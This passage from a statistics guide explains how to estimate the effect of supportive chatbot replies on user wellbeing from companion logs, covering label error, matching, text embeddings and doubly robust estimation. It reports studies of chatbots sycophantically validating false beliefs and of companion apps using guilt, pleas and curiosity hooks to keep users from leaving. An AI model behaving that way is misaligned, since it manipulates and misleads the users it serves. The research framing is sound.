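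Agreement of this kind appears in real logs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that go against their values. Where the risk was false beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already thought, and the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Severe cases involving false beliefs were rare, at 0.076% of all conversations. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, and companion logs presumably contain far more of those conversations than Claude's do.

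If comfort, validation and agreement with beliefs are all labelled supportive, the estimate depends on how common each is, just as it depends on the mixture of alternatives. Suppose comfort and validation each raise the share of users who are well by 6 percentage points, while agreement lowers it by 10. If agreement makes up 10% of the replies labelled supportive, their average effect is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4 points. If an update makes the chatbot more agreeable and agreement rises to 30% of these replies, the average falls to 1.2 points, even though the effect of each kind of reply is unchanged.

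### Finding out how the user is

An operator can measure the outcome in four main ways, which differ in what they capture and in whom they leave out.

| Measure | What it captures | When | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of later messages | The emotional tone of what the user types | From the next message onwards | Users who don't write again |
| Ratings | Approval of a reply or a conversation | Usually straight away | Users who don't rate |
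| Return visits | Whether the user opens the app again | Days or weeks later | Users who switch accounts; nobody's feelings are recorded |
| Surveys | Self-reported loneliness, mood or dependence | Whenever the operator asks | Users who don't see the survey or don't answer it |

A classifier can score the sentiment of every message in the log, but the scores are hard to interpret. A comforting reply may lead the user to describe the problem more fully, which would make her next messages sadder even if she felt better for having written them. Analysts can ask users about their wellbeing directly in a survey, but few operators have survey answers for many of the users in their logs.

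Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined surveys with usage logs in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Researchers at OpenAI, working with the MIT Media Lab, ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to the chatbot aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with heavy users. Heavy users were those who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

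The researchers used 25 classifiers. Five checked whole conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 checked for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Heavy users triggered all the classifiers more often than the random sample did. But of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who wrote mainly in English, the majority rarely or never triggered most classifiers, while a few triggered them in over half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with the MIT Media Lab, notes that platform-wide averages could miss effects on so small a group. An analyst studying support on a general assistant would have a similar problem, because most conversations there don't call for support.

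In November 2024, Phang and colleagues also showed users an 11-question survey and received 4,076 responses. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But the researchers could link survey answers to classified conversations for only about 400 people. If half of a group that size had received support and about 40% were well, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish the 5-point effect in the earlier example from chance.

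Most of the questions were about ChatGPT, such as whether respondents would be upset to lose access to it, rather than about the user's life. None measured current loneliness or mood. The closest were whether ChatGPT had supported people in coping with difficult emotional situations and whether using it had changed their desire to interact with others. Both questions require users to judge for themselves the causal effect that the analysis is supposed to estimate.

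Short published scales measure loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence and problematic chatbot use. Phang and colleagues used them in a randomised trial that accompanied their study of ChatGPT use. An operator could ask a random sample of users such questions before the supportive reply being studied and again a week later. The second survey should reach people outside the app, because studying only the users who stay creates another bias. Phang and colleagues recruited survey respondents through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, which only visitors to the site could see.

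### Approval and engagement

Operators already have ratings and return visits, but these may be poor substitutes for measures of wellbeing. Sharma and colleagues compared ratings with disempowerment potential in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to lead users to false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions out of line with their own values all received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

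The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted or made judgements against their own values, probably because the signs of those harms often included regret. So ratings may reflect only the harms that users have noticed. For example, a user would probably give a thumbs up to a reply that confirmed her mistaken suspicion about her sister.

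This evidence is limited because users chose which conversations to rate, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Disempowerment potential also differs from low wellbeing, since a person can be content with a false belief for a long time. The comparison does show that approval can be higher for conversations that most operators would want fewer of.

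*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides experimental evidence on engagement by examining how companions reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 conversations across six apps and sent a farewell after four exchanges. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user in the conversation, for example by appealing to guilt or curiosity, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies.

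The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After an ordinary farewell, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent another 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five manipulative replies increased engagement. Curiosity explained the increase after the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five, but greater enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases.

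The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. A sentiment classifier could easily mislabel the polite replies as happy.

One of the five replies told users that the chatbot existed solely for them and needed them to stay. A coder could reasonably label that relational caring, so a scheme for supportive replies needs a rule that excludes pleas and demands. Another 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The plea scored 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. The "one more thing" reply, which held people longest, scored 43, statistically indistinguishable from the neutral farewell.

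De Freitas and colleagues found that a message can increase engagement without people enjoying themselves more. They measured a few minutes of extra chatting, not wellbeing or return visits over weeks, so their results don't show that heavily engaged users are worse off. A supportive reply can also reduce engagement while helping the user, as when someone feels comforted, closes the app and phones a friend.

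### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Suppose a chatbot randomly chooses 1,000 of 2,000 distressed users to receive a supportive reply. A week later, 450 of them (45%) are well, compared with 400 (40%) of the other 1,000. The labelling model correctly labels 80% of the supportive replies and wrongly labels 10% of the other replies as supportive. Its mistakes are unrelated to how the users fare.

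The model labels 900 replies as supportive, of which 800 really are. Of those 900 users, 360 + 40 = 400 are well, or 44.4%. Among the 1,100 users whose replies it labels as other, 90 + 360 = 450 are well, or 40.9%. The apparent effect is 3.5 points instead of 5, because each labelled group contains some users who belong in the other. In general, if $p$ is the share of replies labelled supportive that really are supportive, and $q$ is the share of replies labelled other that really are other, then

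$$\text{observed difference} = (p + q - 1) \times \text{true difference}.$$

Here $p$ is 0.889 and $q$ is 0.818, so the measured difference is 0.71 times the true one. Random mistakes in a yes-or-no outcome shrink it further. If the outcome label is also wrong for one user in five in every group, the apparent effect falls to about 2.1 points. Random error in a numerical score, such as a loneliness scale, does not change the average difference but makes it harder to distinguish from chance.

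Random error in measuring a confounder can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In the earlier log of 10,000 conversations, comparing equally distressed users gave the correct effect of +5 points. If the distress label is wrong for one in ten distressed users and one in ten calm ones, the same adjustment gives −2.1 points. Each labelled group then contains both distressed and calm users, and the distressed ones are still more likely to have received support, so part of the original bias remains. An error rate of one in ten isn't unusually high. The two models that labelled user turns for Chu and colleagues disagreed on 13.5% of them, although some of those disagreements may have been between one kind of distress and another.

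Errors shared by the treatment and outcome labels can make support appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose another 2,000 distressed users are randomly assigned supportive or other replies, and support has no effect, so 40% of each group are well a week later. Half the users habitually write warmly and half curtly, and 40% of each half are well. The analyst gives one language model each user's whole record, including the following week's messages, and uses it to label whether the assigned reply was supportive and whether the user ended up well. Warm writing makes the model more likely to answer yes to both questions. It labels 70% of the replies to warm writers and 30% of the replies to curt writers as supportive, and it labels 60% of the warm writers and 20% of the curt writers as well.

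| User's style | Reply labelled | Conversations | Labelled well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Supportive | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Warm | Other | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Curt | Supportive | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Curt | Other | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| All | Supportive | 1,000 | 480 | 48% |
| All | Other | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |

Support now appears to raise the share of users who are well by 16 percentage points. Checking the totals would not reveal the error, because the model labels the correct share of replies as supportive (half) and the correct share of users as being well (40%). A larger log would only make the false effect look more certain.

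Published studies sometimes use labels that could share errors in this way. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users, but the same model rated both from the same transcripts, so some of the association could come from how the model rates emotional conversations. Their finding about thumbs-up ratings is less prone to this problem because users gave those ratings.

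Conversation length is another possible source of shared error. Phang and colleagues warn that long conversations will collect more false positives if a conversation counts as positive whenever any message triggers a classifier. With an error rate of 1% per message, a 10-message conversation has about a 10% chance of at least one false positive, and a 100-message conversation has a 63% chance. If the outcome is return visits, and people who have long conversations return more often, supportive replies will appear to bring them back. The researchers tested a correction that scores each conversation by the chance that a fixed number of its messages, drawn at random, would include a positive one. Labelling a single index reply avoids the problem.

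### Keeping the errors apart

The simplest precaution is to label replies and outcomes in separate passes. One pass uses only the text up to and including the reply being labelled, and the other uses only what the user wrote afterwards. Chu and colleagues labelled user and chatbot turns separately so that one label would not influence the other, although each prompt still contained earlier turns from both sides.

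Separate passes wouldn't fully solve the problem in the invented example, because a user who writes warmly does so both before and after the reply. Hiding the user's words from whoever labels the reply would help, but it would also make ambiguous replies harder to classify, such as "That's a lot", which could be comfort or a comment on a price. A survey would be a better remedy if writing style doesn't affect how people answer it. In the example, 40% of users in both labelled groups would then report being well, so the false effect would disappear.

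Human coders need blinding as well. They shouldn't know how the user fared, and preferably not what result the study expects.

The analyst can use a human-coded subsample to estimate how often the model's labels are wrong. In the coin-toss example, comparing those labels with reliable human ones would give the factor of 0.71, and dividing the observed 3.5 points by 0.71 would recover the true 5. This correction works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, so the analyst should check whether the error rates differ between users who were later well and users who weren't. The rates must also come from the same chatbot and period as the log, because $p$ and $q$ depend on how common supportive replies are.

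Rare categories require oversampling. A random sample of 300 replies from the corpus of Chu and colleagues would contain only about six that Gemini labelled as boundary-setting, pushback or referral, which is too few to estimate an error rate. They stratified their validation sample for this or a similar reason, and an analyst who does the same has to weight the results to match the proportions in the full log.

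Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Analysts who use such labels as a treatment or an outcome need to know how often they match human ratings exactly, and whether the errors tend to be too high or too low.

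## Matching conversations that received support with conversations that did not

Once the replies are labelled and wellbeing is measured, the analyst can compare users who received support with similar users who didn't. In the invented log of 10,000 conversations, this only required separating distressed users from calm ones. A real log contains dozens of variables and a lot of text, and hardly any two conversations are alike in all of it. Matching pairs each conversation that received a supportive reply with at least one that was similar up to the reply but received the alternative.

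It's best to finish the matching before looking at any outcomes. King and Nielsen point out in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (2019) that choosing among several unbiased estimates after seeing them produces a biased one. Suppose five reasonable ways of matching give effects between 1 and 7 points, and the researcher publishes the 7. Over many such studies, chance errors will make the published effects too high more often than too low, even if every researcher is trying to be fair.

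### Variables fixed before the reply

The first step is to list whatever might have influenced both the index reply and the user's later wellbeing. For a companion log, this list would include at least the following.

| Variable | Why it may matter | How to match on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent messages | The chatbot responds to them, and they reflect the user's troubles | Topic, level of despair and similarity of wording |
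| Earlier mood | Low mood tends to persist and affects what the user types | Last survey score, and whether mood was rising or falling |
| Earlier use | Heavy users may differ from light users | Messages and active days in the previous two weeks |
| Tenure | Long-standing users have more stored memories and may react differently to comfort | Bands, such as under a month or over a year |
| Time | People write about different things at 3 a.m. and at noon | Hour, weekday and calendar week |
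| Model version | Updates change both the supportive replies and the alternatives | Exactly |
| Persona | A warm character comforts more and may attract lonelier users | Exactly, or by type of character |

All of these must date from before the index reply, so "messages sent this week" qualifies only if the week ended before the reply.

King and Nielsen consider it reasonable to match on any variable known to affect either the treatment or the outcome. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) explain an exception in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*. If a variable influences the outcome only through the treatment, adjusting for it can amplify the bias from any hidden confounder. Suppose an operator randomly switches on a warmer setting for a single reply in some conversations. Matching on that setting would remove harmless differences in who received support, so a larger share of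 the remaining differences would come from hidden causes.

### Finding a match

Exact matching pairs conversations that have the same value on every variable. It is easy to understand, but 20 yes-or-no variables allow more than a million combinations, so most supported conversations would have no match. Analysts can loosen the requirement by grouping each variable's values into bands and matching exactly on the bands, which is called coarsened exact matching.

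Distance matching instead combines the differences between two conversations into one number and picks the nearest candidate. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, scales each difference by how much the variable varies and allows for correlations between variables. Propensity-score matching reduces all the variables to the probability of a supportive reply, usually estimated with a logistic regression, and pairs conversations with similar probabilities.

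With either kind of matching, the nearest candidate may still be a poor match, so the analyst sets a caliper, the largest difference allowed within a pair. A narrow caliper gives closer matches but leaves more supported conversations without a match. The analyst also has to decide whether one unsupported conversation can be matched to several supported ones. Allowing this usually improves the matches, but the estimate then depends more on a few users.

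The matched estimate of the ATT is the average difference between each supported user and her matches:

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}}=\frac{1}{n_M}\sum_{i\in M}\Big(Y_i-\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{j\in C_i}Y_j\Big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of supported conversations that have a match, $n_M$ is their number, and $C_i$ is the set of unsupported conversations matched to conversation $i$.

The next table shows four invented conversations with the same model version, persona and tenure. Mood and wellbeing are survey scores from 0 to 100, and text similarity runs from 0 to 1.

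| | Index reply | User's latest message | Mood before | Probability of support | Text similarity to A | Wellbeing a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supportive | "My boss moved the deadline again and I'm so tired of this job." | 45 | 0.55 | – | 58 |
| B | Advice | "They cut our team and I'm sick of covering everyone's shifts." | 44 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 54 |
| C | Advice | "My boss moved the deadline again and I'm so tired of everything." | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 33 |
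| D | Supportive | "Dad died a year ago today and I can't stop crying." | 20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 40 |

B is a good match for A because both users were fed up with work and in a similar mood, and the chatbot was about equally likely to comfort either of them. The two users' wellbeing differs by 4 points.

Matching on text alone would pair A with C, because their wording is almost identical. But "tired of everything" suggests something much worse than "tired of this job", and C's user was in a far lower mood before the chatbot replied. Comparing A with C gives a difference of 25 points, most of which is not due to support. A caliper of 5 points on earlier mood would rule C out.

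D has no match because this chatbot comforts almost everyone who mentions a bereavement, and the log contains no comparable user who received advice. Pairing D with C, the closest in mood, would give a benefit of 7 points, but it would compare a grieving user with one in despair about work. The analyst should leave D out and report that the estimate doesn't cover bereaved users.

### The argument over propensity scores

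Two conversations can have the same propensity score for different reasons. Suppose a chatbot comforts half of the distressed users who talk to its "coach" persona and half of the calm users who talk to its "friend" persona. All of these users have a score of 0.5, so matching on the score may pair a distressed user with a calm one.

King and Nielsen object to propensity-score matching. They argue that it approximates an experiment that tosses a coin for each user, while matching on the variables themselves approximates a better experiment, which first groups similar users and then tosses the coin within each group. They also describe a "PSM paradox". Narrowing the caliper improves balance at first, but once the remaining users are about as balanced as coin tosses would make them, narrowing it further discards users more or less at random and makes the groups less alike.

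One reply is that differences within pairs are due to chance and cancel out over many pairs. This follows from the theorem that, among users with exactly the same score, the recorded variables have the same distribution in both groups, and the treatment is as good as random with respect to them. *Propensity Score Matching* (2024), a paper about whether the paradox should worry researchers, uses this theorem when it sets out the case for the method.

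The disagreement matters less as the number of pairs grows. Suppose half the users with a score of 0.5 are distressed and half are calm. Suppose also that, as in the earlier log, 40% of the distressed and 70% of the calm would be well without support. With 20 randomly formed pairs, chance differences between the two groups in the number of distressed users would typically shift the estimate by nearly 5 points, as much as the effect itself. With 200 pairs, the shift would be about 1.5 points, and with 2,000 pairs, about 0.5. Matching on distress would remove this source of error at any sample size. An operator with a million labelled conversations can therefore largely ignore the paradox, but it is a more serious problem in a study of a few hundred users.

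King and Nielsen don't object to other uses of propensity scores, such as weighting users or grouping those with similar scores. They also accept that matching on the scores reduces imbalance when the two groups start out very different, though they doubt that such data are much use for causal inference. A sensible compromise is to limit candidates to those with similar scores, using a caliper, and then choose the closest match on the variables that matter most, such as mood and despair.

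### Matching on what users wrote

Much of what the chatbot responds to is in the user's messages, which researchers must convert to numbers before matching. Roberts and colleagues use a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text by how much of it belongs to each group. Matching on topics alone can miss important differences. In their example, a Chinese censor treats two posts about a large public march differently because one calls it a protest and the other a holiday parade. Their method therefore also matches on how strongly the words within each topic predict the treatment. Matching only on the probability of treatment could pair texts on different subjects, such as a post about a protest and a pornographic one that censors were equally likely to remove.

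They tested the method on the text of 3,201 academic articles, with a simulated treatment and a simulated outcome. The confounder was whether an article used quantitative methods, which human coders had recorded but the matching procedure didn't use. The true effect was −0.2. Over 1,000 simulations, the unadjusted estimate was too low by 0.113 on average. Matching on topics reduced this error to 0.034, and the full method reduced it to 0.022. But the full method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 83% of the time, so they overstated the certainty of the results even in a favourable test.

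Matching is probably harder in a companion log, because the main confounder is how the user feels. Roberts and colleagues print some of the matched pairs from their study of censorship, including two posts about protests in the city of Shifang. The censored post describes residents furiously refusing to serve food to the police. Its match is a calm announcement that the authorities have cancelled the industrial project behind the protests. The posts share a topic but differ sharply in tone. Roberts and colleagues advise analysts to change the method if sentiment or another feature beyond topics and words is a confounder, as sentiment almost certainly is in a companion log.

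In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) compared 130 ways of matching text on 3,361 news articles from Fox News and CNN, and asked people to rate the similarity of 505 pairs from 0 to 10. Simple word counts did best when combined with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two texts agree in the proportions of the words they use. One version found 582 pairs with an average rating of about 7, while a method using ten broad topics found 1,605 pairs with an average rating of only 1.4. However, the raters were judging whether two articles covered the same event, and Mozer and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods may not hold for features such as tone. Conversations A and C would be an excellent match by a word-count measure.

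Their second study compared 2,401 intensive-care patients with sepsis, some of whom received a heart scan. Nurses' admission notes mentioned Lasix, a drug often used for heart failure, for 10% of the scanned patients and 28% of the others. Matching on propensity scores from the numerical records barely reduced this gap. Matching on the notes as well, within a caliper of 0.1 standard deviations of the propensity score, reduced it considerably. Yet the estimated effect of the scan on survival hardly changed, from 4.8 to 5.0 percentage points. Text matching can reduce an imbalance that remains after matching on numerical variables, but better balance on one feature doesn't necessarily change the estimated effect.

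Newer methods often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds, that a language model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but the similarity also reflects subject, style, length and much else, and hopelessness may be only a small part of it. Suppose an embedding had just three numbers, for work, family and hopelessness. If conversation A were (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and C were (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), their cosine similarity would be 0.92, even though C is five times as high on hopelessness. A message about a sister who forgot a birthday might be (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). It has the same level of hopelessness as A, but its similarity to A is only 0.23. Real embeddings don't have a labelled number for hopelessness, which makes the problem harder to notice.

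Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, address this by training the embedding for the task. Their model learns to predict both the treatment and the outcome from the text, because a feature that doesn't help predict both can't be a confounder. They tested it on 11,778 computer science papers with simulated outcomes and a true effect of 6 percentage points. The unadjusted estimate was 14 points, and the adapted embedding gave 7 or 9, depending on the formula. An off-the-shelf embedding from BERT, the same language model, gave −25 or −28, far worse than not adjusting. BERT dates from 2018 and newer embeddings may do better, but general-purpose training still doesn't ensure that an embedding preserves the confounder that matters in a given log. Because the adapted embedding is trained on outcomes, the analyst should train it on one set of users and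 estimate the effect on another.

Embeddings can also contain too much information. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) studies cases where the text used for adjustment includes the treatment itself. If an analyst embedded the whole conversation, including the index reply, the embedding would reveal which users received support, and the two groups would no longer overlap. The paper proves that if the lowest possible error rate in predicting the treatment from the embedding is $R$, then the share of texts with propensity scores between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ is at most $R/\alpha$. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of conversations could have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

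In a usage log, the solution is to embed only the text before the index reply. But this isn't enough for an analyst who wants the effect of comfort with the reply's other features held fixed, because the embedding leaves those features out along with the comfort. For treatments defined by particular words, Neubrander and colleagues recommend removing those words before creating the embedding. An analyst could likewise remove phrases such as "I'm here for you" from the reply and embed the rest, though comforting replies often have no distinctive words to remove.

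For companion logs, the best approach is probably to measure despair separately, match closely on it, and use text similarity only to choose among the remaining candidates. People should then read some of the pairs, as Roberts and colleagues recommend. A useful test is to show raters both conversations in a pair, up to the index reply and in random order, and ask which user seems worse off. If they pick the supported user much more or less than half the time, an important difference remains between the supported and unsupported users.

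### Checking balance and saying who is left

Reading pairs helps with the text. For the other variables, analysts usually check balance with the standardised difference,

$$d=\frac{\bar X_1-\bar X_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_0^2)/2}},$$

where $\bar X_1$ and $\bar X_0$ are the averages among supported and unsupported users and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation puts mood, tenure and message counts on the same scale. In the log of 10,000 conversations, 67% of supported users and 18% of unsupported users were distressed, a standardised difference of 1.13.

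Researchers often accept standardised differences below 0.25, and some require them to be below 0.1. Even 0.2 can be too large for an important confounder. If matching reduced the difference in distress to 0.2, 67% of the supported users would be distressed, compared with 57% of their matches. Distress lowers the share of users who are well by 30 percentage points in this example, so this imbalance would cut the estimated effect from 5 points to about 2. The same standardised difference would hardly matter for a variable that barely affects wellbeing, such as the day of the week. The limit should therefore be strictest for the variables that best predict the outcome.

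If balance is poor, the analyst changes the matching and checks again, still without looking at outcomes. The new matching often drops more supported conversations, which changes the group that the estimate describes. For example, in a study by Roberts and colleagues of whether articles by women receive fewer citations, the women's articles that had a match were on average three years older than women's articles overall and 8 percentage points more likely to have a tenured author.

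Suppose 450 of the 4,500 supported conversations in the companion log were about bereavement and had no match. If support raised the share of users who were well by 14 points among the bereaved and 4 points among everyone else, the ATT would still be 5 points, but the matched estimate would be 4. That estimate would be correct for the 4,050 users who had a match, but it would be a poor guide to whether a chatbot should comfort the bereaved, and more careful matching would not improve it.

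### From matched users to an estimate

Because matches are rarely perfect, analysts often combine them with a statistical model or replace them with weighting. The doubly robust estimator, also known as augmented inverse-probability weighting, uses two models. One, $\hat\mu_0(X)$, predicts how a user with recorded variables $X$ would fare after the alternative reply. The other, $\hat e(X)$, estimates the propensity score. For the ATT, the formula is

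$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{S_i=1}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i)\big)-\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{S_i=0}\frac{\hat e(X_i)}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i)\big),$$

where $n_1$ is the number of supported conversations. The first sum compares each supported user with the model's prediction of how she would have fared otherwise. The second measures how far those predictions are off among unsupported users, giving more weight to users who resemble the supported ones, and subtracts the error.

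"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. In the log of 10,000 conversations, suppose the outcome model leaves out distress and gives every user a 64.5% chance of being well after an unsupportive reply. The first sum is then 55.0 − 64.5 = −9.5 points, the same misleading result as the raw comparison. If the propensity scores are correct, at 0.75 for distressed users and 0.25 for calm ones, each unsupported distressed user gets a weight of 3 and each unsupported calm user a weight of one third. The second sum is then −14.5 points, and subtracting it from the first gives the true effect, −9.5 − (−14.5) = +5.0 points.

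If the outcome model is right and the propensity model is wrong, the first sum is already 5.0 and the second is zero. But if both models leave out distress, the estimate is −9.5.

Double robustness doesn't correct for a confounder missing from the log, because both models lack it. It doesn't correct for badly measured variables either. In the version of this log where one distress label in ten was wrong, the doubly robust estimate would be −2.1 points, the same as with the simpler adjustment, even if both models fitted the recorded labels perfectly. Double robustness also can't make up for a lack of overlap. An unsupported user with a propensity score of 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so one unusual person could determine the result. Veitch and colleagues excluded texts with scores above 0.97 or below 0.03, which also changes whom the estimate applies to.

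The standard error has to account for the same people appearing repeatedly. Suppose 4,000 conversations come from 400 users with ten conversations each, and the correlation between two outcomes from the same user is 0.4. The variance of the average outcome is then 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 times as large as it would be for 4,000 separate people, so the average is only as precise as one from about 870 independent conversations. Clustering the standard errors by user corrects for this.

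Many analysts get standard errors from the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. As Roberts and colleagues note, Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens showed in 2008 that this can give the wrong standard error for matching estimators, even in very large samples. An alternative formula they published in 2006 works in some settings. They had also shown that matching estimates can approach the truth unusually slowly as the sample grows. When conversations are matched on several continuous variables, small differences within pairs can cause a bias that shrinks more slowly than the confidence interval, so a huge log could give a precise but slightly wrong answer.

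Roberts and colleagues use ordinary standard errors from a regression on the matched sample, as is standard in political science. They acknowledge that none of these approaches accounts for uncertainty in how the topic model summarises the text. For a companion log, it is usually safer to use the doubly robust estimator and bootstrap it by resampling whole users, because the bootstrap's problem is specific to matching.

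### Replika users on Reddit

In the Reddit study by Yuan and colleagues, the treatment is using a companion rather than receiving support, so users count as treated whether their Replika constantly comforted them or mostly told jokes. The study is still one of the largest published attempts to apply these methods to AI companions.

The comparison groups were 13,383 people from forums about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 13,016 from forums about voice assistants, and 10,055 who hadn't posted about AI assistants. People in the last group had no natural start date, so the researchers gave them placebo dates that matched the pattern of start dates among Replika users.

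The propensity model used four kinds of variable from Reddit: how much people posted, their 500 most common words, psychological categories of words, and how often their posts showed signs of distress such as loneliness, depression or grief. The researchers divided the scores into 100 equal bands and compared users within each band. This method, called stratification, is one of the uses of propensity scores that King and Nielsen don't criticise. The researchers dropped people with extreme scores and bands with fewer than five users in either group, which left 70 bands. The largest standardised difference between the groups fell from 0.42 to 0.23, just under their limit of 0.25.

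Only 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users remained. The other 43% were probably the users least like anyone in the comparison groups, and may well have included the most devoted. The researchers weighted each band by its number of Replika users, so their estimate is closer to the average effect on the Replika users who remained (an ATT), although they call it an average treatment effect.

They also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 1.0% to 1.8% among Replika users and from 0.8% to 1.0% in the comparison group, the estimate would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 percentage points. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, including unrecorded ones such as a gloomier temperament. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same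 amount without Replika. They checked graphs of the year before the start date for signs that the groups were already diverging.

The next table gives their difference-in-differences estimates, in percentage points, for the share of posts that automated classifiers flagged.

| Posts expressing | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
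| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

Some of these effects sound much larger in the within-band comparison, where the increase in loneliness is 63% to 106%, presumably because few posts express loneliness to begin with. The two methods also produce different results in places. Compared with voice assistant users, Replika users showed 20% less anxiety in the within-band comparison but no significant change in the difference-in-differences analysis.

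Some results depend on the comparison group. Replika users' posting frequency fell relative to that of chatbot users but rose relative to that of voice assistant users. Their grief-related language became more pleasant relative to both groups, but not relative to people who hadn't posted about assistants. The increases in loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts are more convincing because they appear in all three comparisons.

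These increases could still arise without Replika harming anyone. By definition, nobody had posted in a Replika forum before the start date. The researchers collected each person's entire Reddit history and don't describe removing the forum posts. The later posts might therefore include ones like "my Replika helps when I'm lonely", which the loneliness classifier could flag even if the writer feels better. The comparison groups don't solve this, because people in a forum about Alexa have less reason to mention loneliness.

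The matching variables also describe the whole year before the start date. If a person's relationship ends and she downloads Replika a week later, that week barely affects a yearly average, and she may not mention the break-up on Reddit. She could be matched with someone whose life hasn't changed, and her later posts would express more loneliness for reasons unrelated to the app. Difference-in-differences doesn't remove this bias, because the break-up isn't a constant difference between the groups. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out concurrent life events.

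Even if Replika did cause the increases, we could conclude little about supportive replies. They might help users while another effect of the app, such as less time with friends, harms them more. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the conversations themselves, which Reddit doesn't have.

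## What the logs leave out, and when chance in the model's output helps

Matching adjusts only for recorded differences, and even a full transcript can omit things that affected both the chatbot's reply and the user's later wellbeing. Companion logs have an advantage over most medical records because a chatbot's reply depends only on chance and the data that reached the model, and an operator can store those data. A doctor, by contrast, may choose a treatment because a patient looks pale and never write that down.

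### What a transcript can miss

| Often missing | How it can change the reply | Why it may be related to later wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | The model receives a note that the user's father died in March | Grief lasts |
| Persona | Hidden instructions make a "best friend" comfort more than a "coach" | Lonelier users may choose the friend |
| Tone of voice | A voice model processes the sound, but the transcript has only the words | A shaky voice can be a sign of distress |
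| Routing | The platform passes some messages to a different model | The platform may choose those messages for signs of distress |
| Regenerated replies | The user asks for new versions until one suits her | Unhappier users may ask more often |
| Outside events | The user hints at a break-up in words that the analyst's coding scheme doesn't capture | Break-ups hurt |

Some changes to AI companions leave no trace in the conversation. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes that platforms made between February 2023 and May 2026. In one, ChatGPT automatically sent some sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to different models. Another was a version of Character.AI for teenagers that restricted romantic and other sensitive conversations. An adult and a teenager could therefore type the same words and get replies from differently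 configured systems, and a transcript without ages or settings wouldn't show this.

Regenerated replies can bias a comparison between comforted and uncomforted users even when the message and context are identical. Suppose 2,000 users send the same message in the same context, and the chatbot comforts a random half of them, which has no effect on their wellbeing. Half the users are in better spirits than their message suggests, and 60% of them will be well a week later, compared with 40% of the other half, who are in worse spirits. Users in worse spirits who don't get a comforting reply regenerate it once, and the new reply is comforting half the time. The log keeps only the final reply.

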